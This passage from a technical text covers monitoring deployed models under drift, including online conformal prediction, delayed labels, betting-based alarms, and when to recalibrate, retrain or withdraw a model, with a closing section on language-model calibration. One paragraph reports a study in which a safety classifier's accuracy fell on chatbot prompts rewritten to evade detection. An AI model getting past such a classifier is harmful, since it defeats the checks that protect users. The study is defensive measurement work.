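This proof makes no assumption about the data. It holds even if thieves study the intervals and choose each day's losses to defeat them.

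However, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With γ = 0.005 and a starting rate of 0.10, the bound is 181/T. After 10,000 steps, which take 27 years with daily forecasts, the miss rate is within 1.8 points of the target. After 500 steps the bound is 36 points, so the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 46%.

In practice the method can do much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices and measured coverage over 500-day windows. For four stocks, coverage stayed within the range that independent misses on 10% of days would produce. With a fixed working rate, coverage strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès had picked these four from 12 stocks because the fixed rate clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also performed well on the others.

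### Choosing the step size

With a larger γ, the working rate responds faster to change but also varies more by chance. With γ = 0.05, the bound after a year of daily forecasts is about 5 points instead of 50, but a single chance miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 points. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the working rate fairly steady while letting it follow the shifts they observed. Their theory suggests a γ proportional to the square root of how much the ideal working rate changes from one step to the next, but nobody knows the size of those changes in advance.

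Gibbs and Candès's later method, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2023; draft 2022), avoids choosing a single γ by running several copies of the update in parallel, each with its own value. Each day it picks one copy at random, favouring those with the lowest recent losses.

A copy's loss depends on how its working rate compares with the rate that would have produced an interval just wide enough. Suppose that rate was 0.04. A slow copy still at 0.10 set its interval too narrow and gets a loss of 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. A fast copy already at 0.03 set its interval slightly too wide and gets a loss of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The method multiplies each copy's weight by an exponential factor that shrinks as its loss grows, then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all the copies. The sharing keeps a copy that had high losses in a calm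 period from losing so much weight that it can't recover when conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès contrast this with an earlier method that adds up all past losses and can be slow to switch to a larger step after a long calm period. Their method still has two settings, the speed of reweighting and the share of weight redistributed, but they report that one choice of these worked across many environments.

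### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

A forecaster who gives an unlimited interval on nine days and an empty one on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage but provides no information about fraud losses. The update can produce almost the same pattern. With γ = 10, a hit raises the working rate from 0.1 to 1.1, so the next interval is empty and misses. That miss lowers the rate to −7.9, and the next eight intervals are unlimited before the rate returns to 0.1. Coverage is exactly 90% if the one ordinary interval in each ten-day cycle is always a hit.

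After 500 steps, the bound is 0.2 points for γ = 10 and 36 points for γ = 0.005. A team that chose the step size with the tightest bound would therefore get the worst intervals.

Gibbs and Candès report a milder form of this criticism, which Bastani and colleagues raised in 2022. The method may reach its target by correcting past mistakes without ever learning the right width, with overly wide intervals offsetting overly narrow ones.

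A team should report more than average coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) also measures coverage over every window of 100 and of 250 steps and reports the largest departure from the target. Chance alone makes the coverage of a 100-day window vary by about 3 points, and the worst of many windows will be further off, so the team should compare its largest departure with the largest in simulations where misses are independent.

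They also report the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus, if the true value falls outside it, a penalty of 2/α times the distance to the nearest endpoint. Suppose the team forecasts losses between €40,000 and €60,000, with α = 0.1. If the true figure is inside the interval, the score is 20,000. If it is €63,000, the score is 20,000 + 20 × 3,000 = 80,000. Lower scores are better, and an infinitely wide interval has an infinite score.

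### Calibrated probabilities without skill

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster's probabilities can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even if the forecaster knows nothing about what causes the events.

The forecaster has to randomise. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so each forecast is at least 50 points from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. But if the forecaster picks at random between two nearby values, the opponent doesn't know which one will come up.

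A simpler method that Foster published in 1999 shows how this works. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and tracks, for each value, how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than those forecasts implied. Suppose there have been four too many rainy days after 30% forecasts and two too few after 40% forecasts. The forecaster now says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the shortage at 40% tends to shrink, and if it stays dry, the excess at 30% does. With these probabilities the two effects nearly balance, so the imbalances grow more slowly than the number of days whatever the opponent does. The remaining error is about the size of the spacing between the values, so a finer grid reduces it.

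Good calibration over a long record is not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the events. If rainy and dry days alternate, forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who notices the pattern can score 0, the best possible score.

### Recalibrating scores as labels arrive

Online recalibration keeps the model's scores, and therefore its skill, but adjusts the probabilities after each label. A simple version is histogram binning that uses the running fraud rate in each score band as the probability.

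For any sequence of n labels in a band, the running average's total squared error exceeds that of the best single replacement, chosen with hindsight, by at most 1 + ln n. For a year of 6,000 labels, that is 9.7, or 0.0016 per payment. By comparison, correcting a score of 0.30 when the true rate is 0.49 improves the Brier score by 0.036. If the fraud rate is drifting, however, even the best single replacement is poor, so the team should average only over a recent window, chosen using the earlier calculation.

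Another version updates b, the shift in Platt's formula. After each label y, with q as the corrected score,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta(y_t - q_t)$$

where η is again a step size. This has the same form as the update in adaptive conformal inference, and the same argument applies. The average of y − q over T labels equals the total change in b divided by ηT, so the average score approaches the fraud rate as long as b stays bounded.

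In the earlier example of label shift, the fraud rate among payments scored at 0.30 rose to 0.49. Correcting this requires b = 0.81. With η = 0.01 and only the 500 monthly labels from this band, the gap between the score and the fraud rate shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 6 after the first month of new labels and to under 2 after the second. These labels start arriving two months after the wave begins because of the label delay.

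Even when nothing changes, the corrected score fluctuates randomly around 0.30 by about 1.5 percentage points. Using η = 0.001 would reduce this to 0.5 points, but adapting would take ten times as many labels.

The update corrects only the average score, so the team should still check each band separately. The team also has to wait until all of a day's labels are settled before updating b, because fraud labels arrive first and would push it too high.

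### When labels arrive late

The true figure for a day's fraud losses takes about 60 days to settle, not one. El Halabi and Brandt analyse a version of adaptive conformal inference for such delays. With a delay of τ steps, it becomes

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

If τ = 60, the result for day 1 changes the working rate for day 61, which in turn affects day 121. Similarly, day 2 affects days 62 and 122. The method therefore runs 60 separate, interleaved sequences, each updated only about six times a year.

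Each sequence behaves like ordinary adaptive conformal inference, so the earlier proof applies to it. Combining the sequences shows that the long-run miss rate still approaches its target, but the bound on the gap between them is 60 times as large. With γ = 0.005, the bound is still above 100 percentage points after 10,000 days and takes 600,000 days, or more than 1,600 years, to fall to 1.8 points.

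Much of this weakness comes from keeping separate sequences. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026), the starting point is a method with a single threshold, which every result adjusts when it arrives. If nonconformity scores lie between 0 and B and no delay exceeds d steps, the miss rate differs from its target by at most

$$\frac{B}{\eta T}+\frac{d+1}{T}$$

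With B = 1, η = 0.005, d = 60 and T = 10,000, the bound is 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the step size here applies to the threshold rather than the working rate. But the delay now adds to the bound instead of multiplying it, because each result improves every later forecast rather than only one in 60. The team has to know the largest possible forecast error in advance. For long delays, a single threshold clearly has the better guarantee.

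### The delay-to-memory ratio

These bounds describe the worst case. Typical performance also depends on whether a late result still says anything about the present. El Halabi and Brandt therefore compare the delay with the memory of the forecast errors, L, the time it takes for the relevant correlation to fall to 37% of its initial value. Their delay-to-memory ratio is

$$r = \frac{\tau}{L}$$

and the share of the correlation that survives the delay is e^(−r). If errors in the fraud forecasts have a memory of 20 days, a 60-day delay gives r = 3 and leaves 5% of the correlation.

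They tested the ratio r on simulated forecast errors with delays of 1 to 40 steps. For each type of error, they compared processes with different memories and checked whether the interval scores scattered less when plotted against r than against the delay. The table shows how much using r reduced the scatter.

| Forecast errors | Reduction in scatter |
|---|---|
| Each error resembles the one before | 79% |
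| Large errors come in clusters (GARCH) | 46% |
| Switching between two averages | 9% |
| Switching between two levels of variability | 27% |
| Switching between both at once | 10% |

The ratio works best when each error resembles the one before. When r was below 1, the intervals generally scored better than they did for independent errors with the same variance, because recent errors helped to predict new ones. In the most persistent process, with a delay of one step, the score was 2.3, compared with about 4.15 for independent errors. Part of that gain came from intervals that missed too often, since coverage in this region was only 83% to 86%. Once r exceeded 1, the advantage disappeared and the best step size fell sharply. When the errors were independent, delay made no difference, and large steps made the intervals worse.

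The ratio r explains little of the overall performance when the errors switch between two regimes, such as calm and turbulent periods. El Halabi and Brandt set each interval from the last 250 errors. If the regime changes often, those errors include many from both regimes, and the interval suits either one moderately well. If it changes rarely, most of the errors may come from the current regime, and the interval fails badly when the other one returns. Performance therefore depends on how long each regime lasts relative to both the 250-step window and the delay, but r compares regime length only with the delay.

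Forecasters often scale an interval by the current level of variability, making it wider in turbulent periods. Even with switching regimes, the ratio r was useful for the narrower question of when this scaling helps. The benefit depended strongly on r, and accounting for r reduced the scatter in the benefit by 83% to 84%. In the clustered-error simulations, scaling generally helped when r was below 1 and did harm when r was above 1, because the level of variability had changed by the time the outcome occurred. A fraud team with r = 3 should therefore not widen its intervals just because the latest settled losses were erratic.

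The ratio doesn't apply to a sudden permanent change, which has no memory length. In the simulations, longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper but did not always make it last longer. After the largest jump in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that the larger steps chosen for long delays may explain the faster recovery. They used no real data, and they picked the best step size for each setting after seeing the results, which a team running a live model can't do.

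### When labels must be requested

Some labels arrive only on request. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that must choose, for each case, between giving a prediction set and requesting the true label. It gets no feedback on whether the sets it gives are right. A payment company would be in this position if it learned the true labels only for payments it sent to investigators instead of scoring.

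Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a list of possible thresholds, from one that gives only the model's top answer to one that gives every label.
2. For each new case, request the label with a small fixed probability ε.
3. When a label arrives, work out how every threshold would have done on that case. A threshold earns a reward only if its set would have contained the label, and tighter thresholds earn more. Count the result 1/ε times, to make up for the cases without labels.
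4. For all other cases, pick a threshold at random, favouring those with the highest estimated rewards, and output its set.

For T cases and M thresholds, with ε = T^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}}$$

where the team chooses β, and a request counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds and a million payments, the method requests 1% of the labels, and coverage is at most 4.7 points below β. With 10,000 payments it requests 4.6%, and the shortfall could be 22 points.

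Skalse and colleagues tested the method on classifying chatbot prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories. They trained the classifier on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. They compared their method, which requested about 5% of the labels, with adaptive conformal inference, which used all of them. Adaptive conformal inference gave smaller prediction sets at similar coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the difference surprisingly small given how few labels their method used.

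The guarantee requires the sequence of cases to be fixed in advance, though an opponent with full knowledge of the method may choose it. It doesn't cover thieves who change their behaviour in response to the system's decisions. Adaptive conformal inference has a guarantee against such thieves, but it requires the result of every prediction.

### When only a few cases can be followed

A hospital may be able to follow only a few patients at a time, and if it stops following one too early, it never learns that patient's outcome. If it fills every slot, it can't follow anyone new until an outcome arrives. Wang and Simeone's method therefore chooses at random which cases to follow and for how long, and gives more weight to outcomes it was less likely to observe.

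If the team can follow K cases at once, the gap between the long-run loss and its target shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), compared with d/T when it can follow every case. For a delay of 60 days and 10,000 daily forecasts, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Cases followed at once | Approximate gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 0.6 |

Five slots therefore achieve much of what 61 would, because each result helps to correct every later forecast. But each forecast occupies a slot for 60 days, so the team can follow only about one in twelve and must give each result about twelve times the weight. A single unusual day can then move the threshold a long way. As with adaptive conformal inference, the guarantee covers only the long-run average.

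Both methods for scarce labels work because the team chooses which labels to collect at random, with known probabilities. For payments that the company always blocks, that probability is zero, and no weighting can correct for the missing labels. If the company lets a random 2% of them through, each label it collects can represent 50 of these payments.

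## Deciding when to recalibrate, retrain or stop

Updating a model's scores after each label can correct their level, but it can't restore the model's ability to rank cases. The fraud team therefore also needs an alarm for when small adjustments are no longer enough, but frequent testing makes false alarms likely. If the team runs a test at the 5% level every week for a year and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, provided the tests are independent.

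Repeated tests on a growing record share data, so they raise fewer false alarms than independent tests would, but still too many. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) repeated an ordinary test set at a 10% false-alarm rate as up to 1,000 simulated cases arrived, and the actual rate soon passed 10%. Dividing the 5% false-alarm allowance among 52 weekly tests prevents this excess but makes each test less sensitive. With about 115 labels a week in the score band near 0.30, the fraud rate would have to differ from the score by 14 percentage points instead of 8 to trigger an alarm.

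### Betting against the model

A test that works like a bet stays valid however often the team looks at it. Imagine a bettor who starts with €1 and suspects that payments scored at 0.30 now have a fraud rate of 0.40. Each fraud multiplies her money by 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, and each honest payment multiplies it by 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. If the model is right, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

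$$0.30\times\frac{0.40}{0.30}+0.70\times\frac{0.60}{0.70}=1$$

Suppose she stops as soon as she has €20. Her average final wealth can't exceed €1, since every bet was fair, so her chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check her wealth after every label and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

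If the fraud rate has changed, her wealth tends to grow. The table shows roughly how many labels she needs if she bets on the correct new rate from the moment it applies.

| Alarm threshold | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Labels needed, new rate 0.40 | Labels needed, new rate 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | At most 5% | 130 | 1,400 |
| €100 | At most 1% | 200 | 2,200 |
| €1,000 | At most 0.1% | 310 | 3,300 |

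Reducing false alarms slows detection, but the size of the change affects the delay more. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 50 slightly more than doubles the delay, while detecting a rise of three points instead of ten takes about 11 times as many labels. The two months before any label arrives add to the delay. The bettor doesn't have to guess the new rate exactly, because she can split her €1 between several bets. With half on 0.40 and half on 0.33, detecting a rise to 0.40 takes about 160 labels.

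Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-value. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) built e-values for checking weather forecasts and found in simulations that they detected miscalibration about as well as tests that require a fixed evaluation period. The threshold must be higher when outcomes arrive late, because the errors of overlapping forecasts can be correlated even when the forecasts are calibrated. For forecasts made k periods ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a threshold of e ln(k)/α, where e is about 2.718 and α is the significance level. For daily fraud losses that settle after 60 days, a 5% test would need a threshold of 223 instead of 20.

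### Restarting the bet

A bettor who bets against a correct model tends to lose. After one month of 500 stable labels, her €1 has typically shrunk to about €0.00002. If the fraud rate then jumps to 0.40, she needs about 610 labels to reach €20, instead of the 130 she would need starting from €1. After a stable year, she needs about 5,900, almost another year's worth.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding a new bettor with €1 at every label and raising an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a threshold c. A bettor who starts when the change occurs has no earlier losses to recover. With c = 6,000, the procedure takes at most about 390 labels on average to detect the jump to 0.40, regardless of how much time passed before the jump.

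The guarantee is weaker, however, because false alarms will eventually occur. The average run length, meaning the expected number of labels before the first false alarm, is at least c, which for the fraud team is a year of labels. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the false-alarm rate instead of the run length often makes detection slower. A team that expects to run a model for years is usually better off accepting an occasional false alarm.

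Two older detectors are still common. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks a classifier's error rate and signals drift when that rate rises about three standard deviations above its lowest recorded level. ADWIN, from 2007, keeps a window of recent values and discards the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. Neither limits false alarms over a whole deployment, although ADWIN limits them at each step. When they monitor a classifier's errors, both can miss a change in calibration that leaves the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers unchanged.

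### Harmful changes and harmless ones

An alarm is useful only if someone should act on it. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a model's average loss has risen by more than a tolerance that the team chooses. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Use labelled cases from before deployment to compute an upper bound on the model's original loss.
2. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower bound on its average loss since deployment, using bounds that remain valid at every moment.
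3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates of the two bounds. The new data may drift, but the cases must be independent and the loss must have a known maximum. The method can monitor the Brier score, which averages a loss over individual cases, but not the ECE, which depends on groups of cases.

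In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points of error. Only sideways shifts, which looked harmless to people, consistently triggered the alarm. In another experiment, three levels of fog were added to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently reduced the coverage of prediction sets by more than five percentage points.

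Averaging the loss since deployment is slow to reveal a change that follows a long calm period, as is a betting test that never restarts. If the loss rises by twice the tolerance after a calm year, the average takes another year to rise by more than the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same remedy, starting a new test at each time point.

Conformal test martingales apply the betting argument to the nonconformity scores used in conformal prediction. A new case's p-value is roughly the share of scores at least as high as its own. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bettor who expects unusual cases can multiply her money by 1.5 − p each time. This multiplier is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9, and it averages 1 when all p-values are equally likely. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) suggests using such martingales to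 decide when to retrain. In that paper, the martingales began rising sharply soon after a change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

A martingale can also rise after a harmless change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, changed the mix of people in American medical-spending data so that the model's intervals covered more true values than before. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. Their own method reweights old cases to match the new inputs, as in importance weighting, and didn't. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone and compares the two:

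| Inputs martingale | Reweighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Rises | Raises an alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Concept drift |

The second diagnosis can be wrong for fraud. If thieves start making small grocery purchases, they change both the mix of payments and the risk of each kind, so both martingales may rise even though retraining is necessary. Prinster and colleagues also corrected the theorem behind their false-alarm guarantee because the theorem had omitted a condition. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

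They compared detection speed on harmful concept drift with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm, first when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, then when the average run length is 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Loss tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Loss tracking, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
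| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the 1% limit but lost most of that advantage under the run-length guarantee. A team that mainly cares about harm can therefore track the loss and restart the test regularly without losing much speed. All these figures are for the case where labels arrive immediately.

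### Are the probabilities wrong, or the ranking?

After an alarm, the team should first rule out faults in the data, such as a missing input or a new way of recording disputes. It then has to find out whether the model still separates fraudulent payments from honest ones.

In the earlier examples, label shift and concept drift raised model B's ECE by almost the same amount, but only concept drift lowered its AUC, from 0.72 to 0.50. Recalibration can't restore the AUC, because it uses only the score, and the score no longer contains any information about which payments are fraudulent.

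Measuring how much a model's ranking has worsened also takes labels. With 1,000 newly labeled cases, 100 of them frauds, model B's AUC has a standard error of about 0.025. A fall from 0.72 to 0.50 would be obvious, but a fall to 0.69 could be chance.

A lower AUC also doesn't prove that retraining will help, because the new cases may be harder to classify. The team should train a candidate model on recent data and compare it with the old model on labelled data from a later period. When Shoeibi and colleagues made a similar comparison, described earlier, newer training data barely improved the AUC, which favoured recalibration.

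### Are there enough new labels?

Shifting every score by one constant takes a few hundred recent labels, while retraining may mean estimating thousands of parameters. Retraining on a short window of recent data can therefore make calibration worse.

In the earlier example, the fraud rate rose from 25% in January to 36% in December and reached 39% in March. Suppose the payments come equally from 100 types of shop, all with the same fraud rate at any given time, but the model scores each type separately, using that type's past rate. A year of labels covers 60 payments per type, but December alone covers only five, so a type with two frauds among those five gets a score of 0.40 and a type with none gets 0.

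| Action before March | ECE in March, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep the model trained on the whole year | About 9 |
| Retrain on December alone | About 17 |
| Keep the yearly model and shift its scores to match December's average | About 6 |

Retraining on one month almost doubles the calibration error because chance differences between shops outweigh the benefit of fresher data. A well-designed model would pull the scores of rare types towards the average, which would reduce this error but not remove it. If the shops' fraud rates had moved in different directions, the single shift would help less.

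A team that needs to retrain but has few recent labels can train on a longer window and fit a small correction on the newest months. The best type of model may also have changed. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023), which discusses monitoring in a health service, recommends considering a completely different model instead of only refitting the old one.

### What does each action cost?

Recalibration is quick and easy to undo. A retrained model can rank cases differently and introduce new faults, so it needs testing from the beginning. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining against the errors it prevents. Over T periods with r retrainings, they minimise

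$$\alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error}_t$$

where error_t is the share of wrong predictions in period t, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

Suppose retraining costs the fraud team €60,000, each wrong decision costs €60, and the model makes 10,000 decisions a month. Retraining then costs as much as 1,000 errors, so α = 0.1. If each month of newer data prevents at most 20 errors a month, a model retrained in month 6 prevents at most 120 errors a month for the remaining seven months of the year, or 840 in total. That is fewer than 1,000, so retraining doesn't pay for itself within the year.

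In practice nobody knows these savings in advance. Regol and colleagues forecast them from the past errors of models trained and tested in different periods, which is the information in a temporal drift matrix. They retrain only if a cautious estimate of the total cost, its 95th percentile, is lower with retraining than without. They compared this with ADWIN and with CARA, a cost-aware method from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. On data about Australian electricity prices, the average number of retrainings and the total cost were:

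| Method | Retraining expensive (α = 0.9) | Retraining cheap (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 retrainings, cost 3.27 | 1.0 retrainings, cost 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 retrainings, cost 2.78 | 0.3 retrainings, cost 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 retrainings, cost 2.69 | 2.5 retrainings, cost 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 retrainings, cost 2.68 | 5.6 retrainings, cost 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because a drift detector's alarms don't depend on the cost of retraining. The forecasting method had the lowest cost over a range of α on six of seven datasets, and CARA did best on the seventh, flight delays. This is fairly strong evidence against retraining at every alarm. But the study measured accuracy, and its methods could only retrain or keep the model, so it doesn't show when recalibration would have been enough.

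### A comparison on 1.35 million loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested both recalibration and retraining on 1,347,681 Lending Club loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a first model on the loans from before 2010 and tested four policies on the following nine years. Yearly recalibration used isotonic regression on the previous year's loans, and yearly retraining used the previous three years. The triggered policy recalibrated only when the inputs had shifted moderately and the ECE was high, and retrained only when the shift was severe. They set the cost of recalibrating at one unit and the cost of retraining at five.

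| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6% | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5% | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 3.2% | 12 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error almost as much as retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. Only the policies that retrained improved the ranking, as the theory predicts. Triggered updates raised AUC by more than half as much as retraining did, but had a higher ECE than either yearly policy.

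Rahman and Tabassum favour triggered updates because these had the lowest volatility, defined as the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in ECE. Improvements also raise volatility by this definition, and a model that was equally bad every year would have a volatility of zero. A version of their policy with one fewer recalibration had a lower mean ECE (2.6%), but they rejected it because its volatility was higher.

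The evidence for triggered updates is also weak in other ways. The study covers one dataset, and the 95% intervals for the policies' volatility overlap. The volatility of the model without updates, 0.032, lies outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078, probably because the researchers resampled whole years at random, which puts distant years side by side and exaggerates the changes between them. They also chose the triggered policy's thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored it, and assumed that each year's loan outcomes were complete by the end of the year.

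The reported cost of 12 units is also inconsistent, because one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7. The extra 5 may be for the initial training, but the model without updates also needed initial training, and its reported cost is 0.

The benefit of retraining may also be overstated. The first model was trained on only the first two and a half years of loans in the dataset, probably far fewer loans than the later models had. Shoeibi and colleagues found that newer training data helped much less at the same lender when the older model was trained on 134,804 loans. Part of the gain in AUC here may therefore come from the amount of training data rather than its recency.

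Evidence from medicine also supports trying recalibration first. The kidney-injury models described earlier lost their calibration but not their ability to rank patients by risk. Chakraborty (2026) simulated a similar failure in *Beyond P-Values*. Over 12 months, the AUC stayed around 0.83 while the ECE rose from 2% to 12%. Neither result, however, comes from comparing ways of updating a model in a working hospital.

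### When to withdraw the model

Sometimes neither recalibration nor retraining can help in time. Chakraborty suggests that when a model's calibration error exceeds a set limit, hospitals should require more human review or temporarily suspend the model's recommendations. A team should withdraw a model when acting on its scores does more harm than the best available alternative, such as simple rules, an older model or staff judgement.

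Suppose staff can check 200 of every 1,000 payments, and used to find 60 frauds by following model B. Now that thieves have learned to imitate ordinary purchases, staff following B find only 20, as many as they would by picking payments at random. Until the team has a better model, using B only gives staff false confidence.

Withdrawing the model is also the right choice when the data change faster than labels arrive. If each gang uses a new method for one month and labels take two months, a retrained model learns only methods the gangs have already abandoned. Retraining more often doesn't help, so the team needs faster labels, inputs that stay informative when the method changes, or a process that doesn't depend on the model.

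A high ECE alone doesn't justify withdrawing a model. Model C's scores are twice as high as they should be, but it ranks payments as well as Model B. The company should stop using Model C's probabilities to block payments automatically, but staff can still use its ranking to decide which payments to check first.

The team can keep running a withdrawn model without acting on its scores, and compare those scores with later labels to see whether a repaired version is ready to return. If the company now lets through payments that the model would have blocked, it also gets labels for those payments, which were missing before, but it bears the losses from any that are fraudulent.

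## Language models whose training data end at a fixed date

The fraud team can retrain its model when thieves change their methods, but a company that rents a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using text collected up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. The weights then normally stay the same until the provider replaces the model.

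### What stays fixed and what changes

A model asked the same question a year later gives each answer the same probability, but the correct answer may have changed, which is called concept drift. If 2% of the answers to some type of question, such as who runs a given ministry, change every month, a model that was 95% confident and right 95% of the time at its cutoff will be right 84% of the time after six months and 66% after 18. Its confidence will still be 95% unless something in the prompt lowers it.

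Users also bring new tasks (covariate shift), on which the model may be just as confident but less often right. Finally, the provider may replace the model, and a correction fitted to the old model's confidence may not suit the new one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that most providers name each version and don't change its weights after release, so a team can keep a separate calibration record for each version. But providers can still change the standing instructions they add to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly named the president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

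A model's training cutoff is only approximate. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the date given by the provider, the date in the model's answer when asked, and the date suggested by a test of its knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025, the model's answer is April 2024, and the test puts boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues add that providers publish these dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has no knowledge of later events, so the only strict limit is the release date.

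### Reading confidence from a language model

A fraud model outputs one score, but there are several ways to get a probability from a language model. Suppose the payment company asks a language model whether a new shop's website matches the goods the shop claims to sell.

- Token probability: the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 as its next token.
- Stated confidence: when the company asks how likely the answer is to be right, the model writes "90%".
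- Agreement between samples: the company asks ten times, with some randomness in the output, and gets "yes" seven times, or 70%.

The three figures can differ, and each has a weakness. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and in longer answers the probability is split between different wordings of the same claim. Stated confidence works with any model, but it is also generated text and need not match the other two figures. Measuring agreement costs ten times as much, and agreement stays high when the model repeats the same mistake. The team has to check whichever figure it uses against outcomes, as it does with fraud scores.

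### How later training alters calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it further to give useful answers. Pretraining minimises the log-loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next. For example, if a token comes next in 60% of similar passages, the model should give it a probability of 0.60.

Later training often rewards right answers instead. Suppose one answer is right with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.40, and the model gives the first with probability q. Its expected reward is

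$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at q = 1. This training therefore pushes both the token probability and the agreement between samples towards 100%, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually penalise large departures from the pretrained model, so the effect is weaker in practice. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows it on multiple-choice questions, where the ECE was 0.7% after pretraining and 7.4% after the later training.

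Later training can also improve calibration if the reward depends on the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model is penalized by the squared error of its stated confidence c. The expected penalty is then 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c², which is lowest at c = 0.60. Outsiders can measure a finished model's calibration but can rarely tell how later training changed it, because most leading models are available only in their finished form.

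### Two models from 2026

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before attempting each problem, the model estimated its chance of solving it. After answering, it estimated the chance that its answer was right. Kale calls this comparison "temporal", but only the attempt separates the two estimates, not months or years.

Kale used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles in English, and had all of them translated into Marathi, an Indian language. Three native speakers wrote another 201 questions about local events, using Marathi news reports published before the models' cutoffs. The table gives the ECE before and after solving.

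| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, English | 19.5% | 19.4% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Mathematics, English | 38.1% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Logic, English | 48.3% | 28.6% | 34.1% | 47.2% |
| Trivia, translated into Marathi | 20.5% | 18.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Local events, Marathi | 42.1% | 28.7% | 37.8% | 25.5% |

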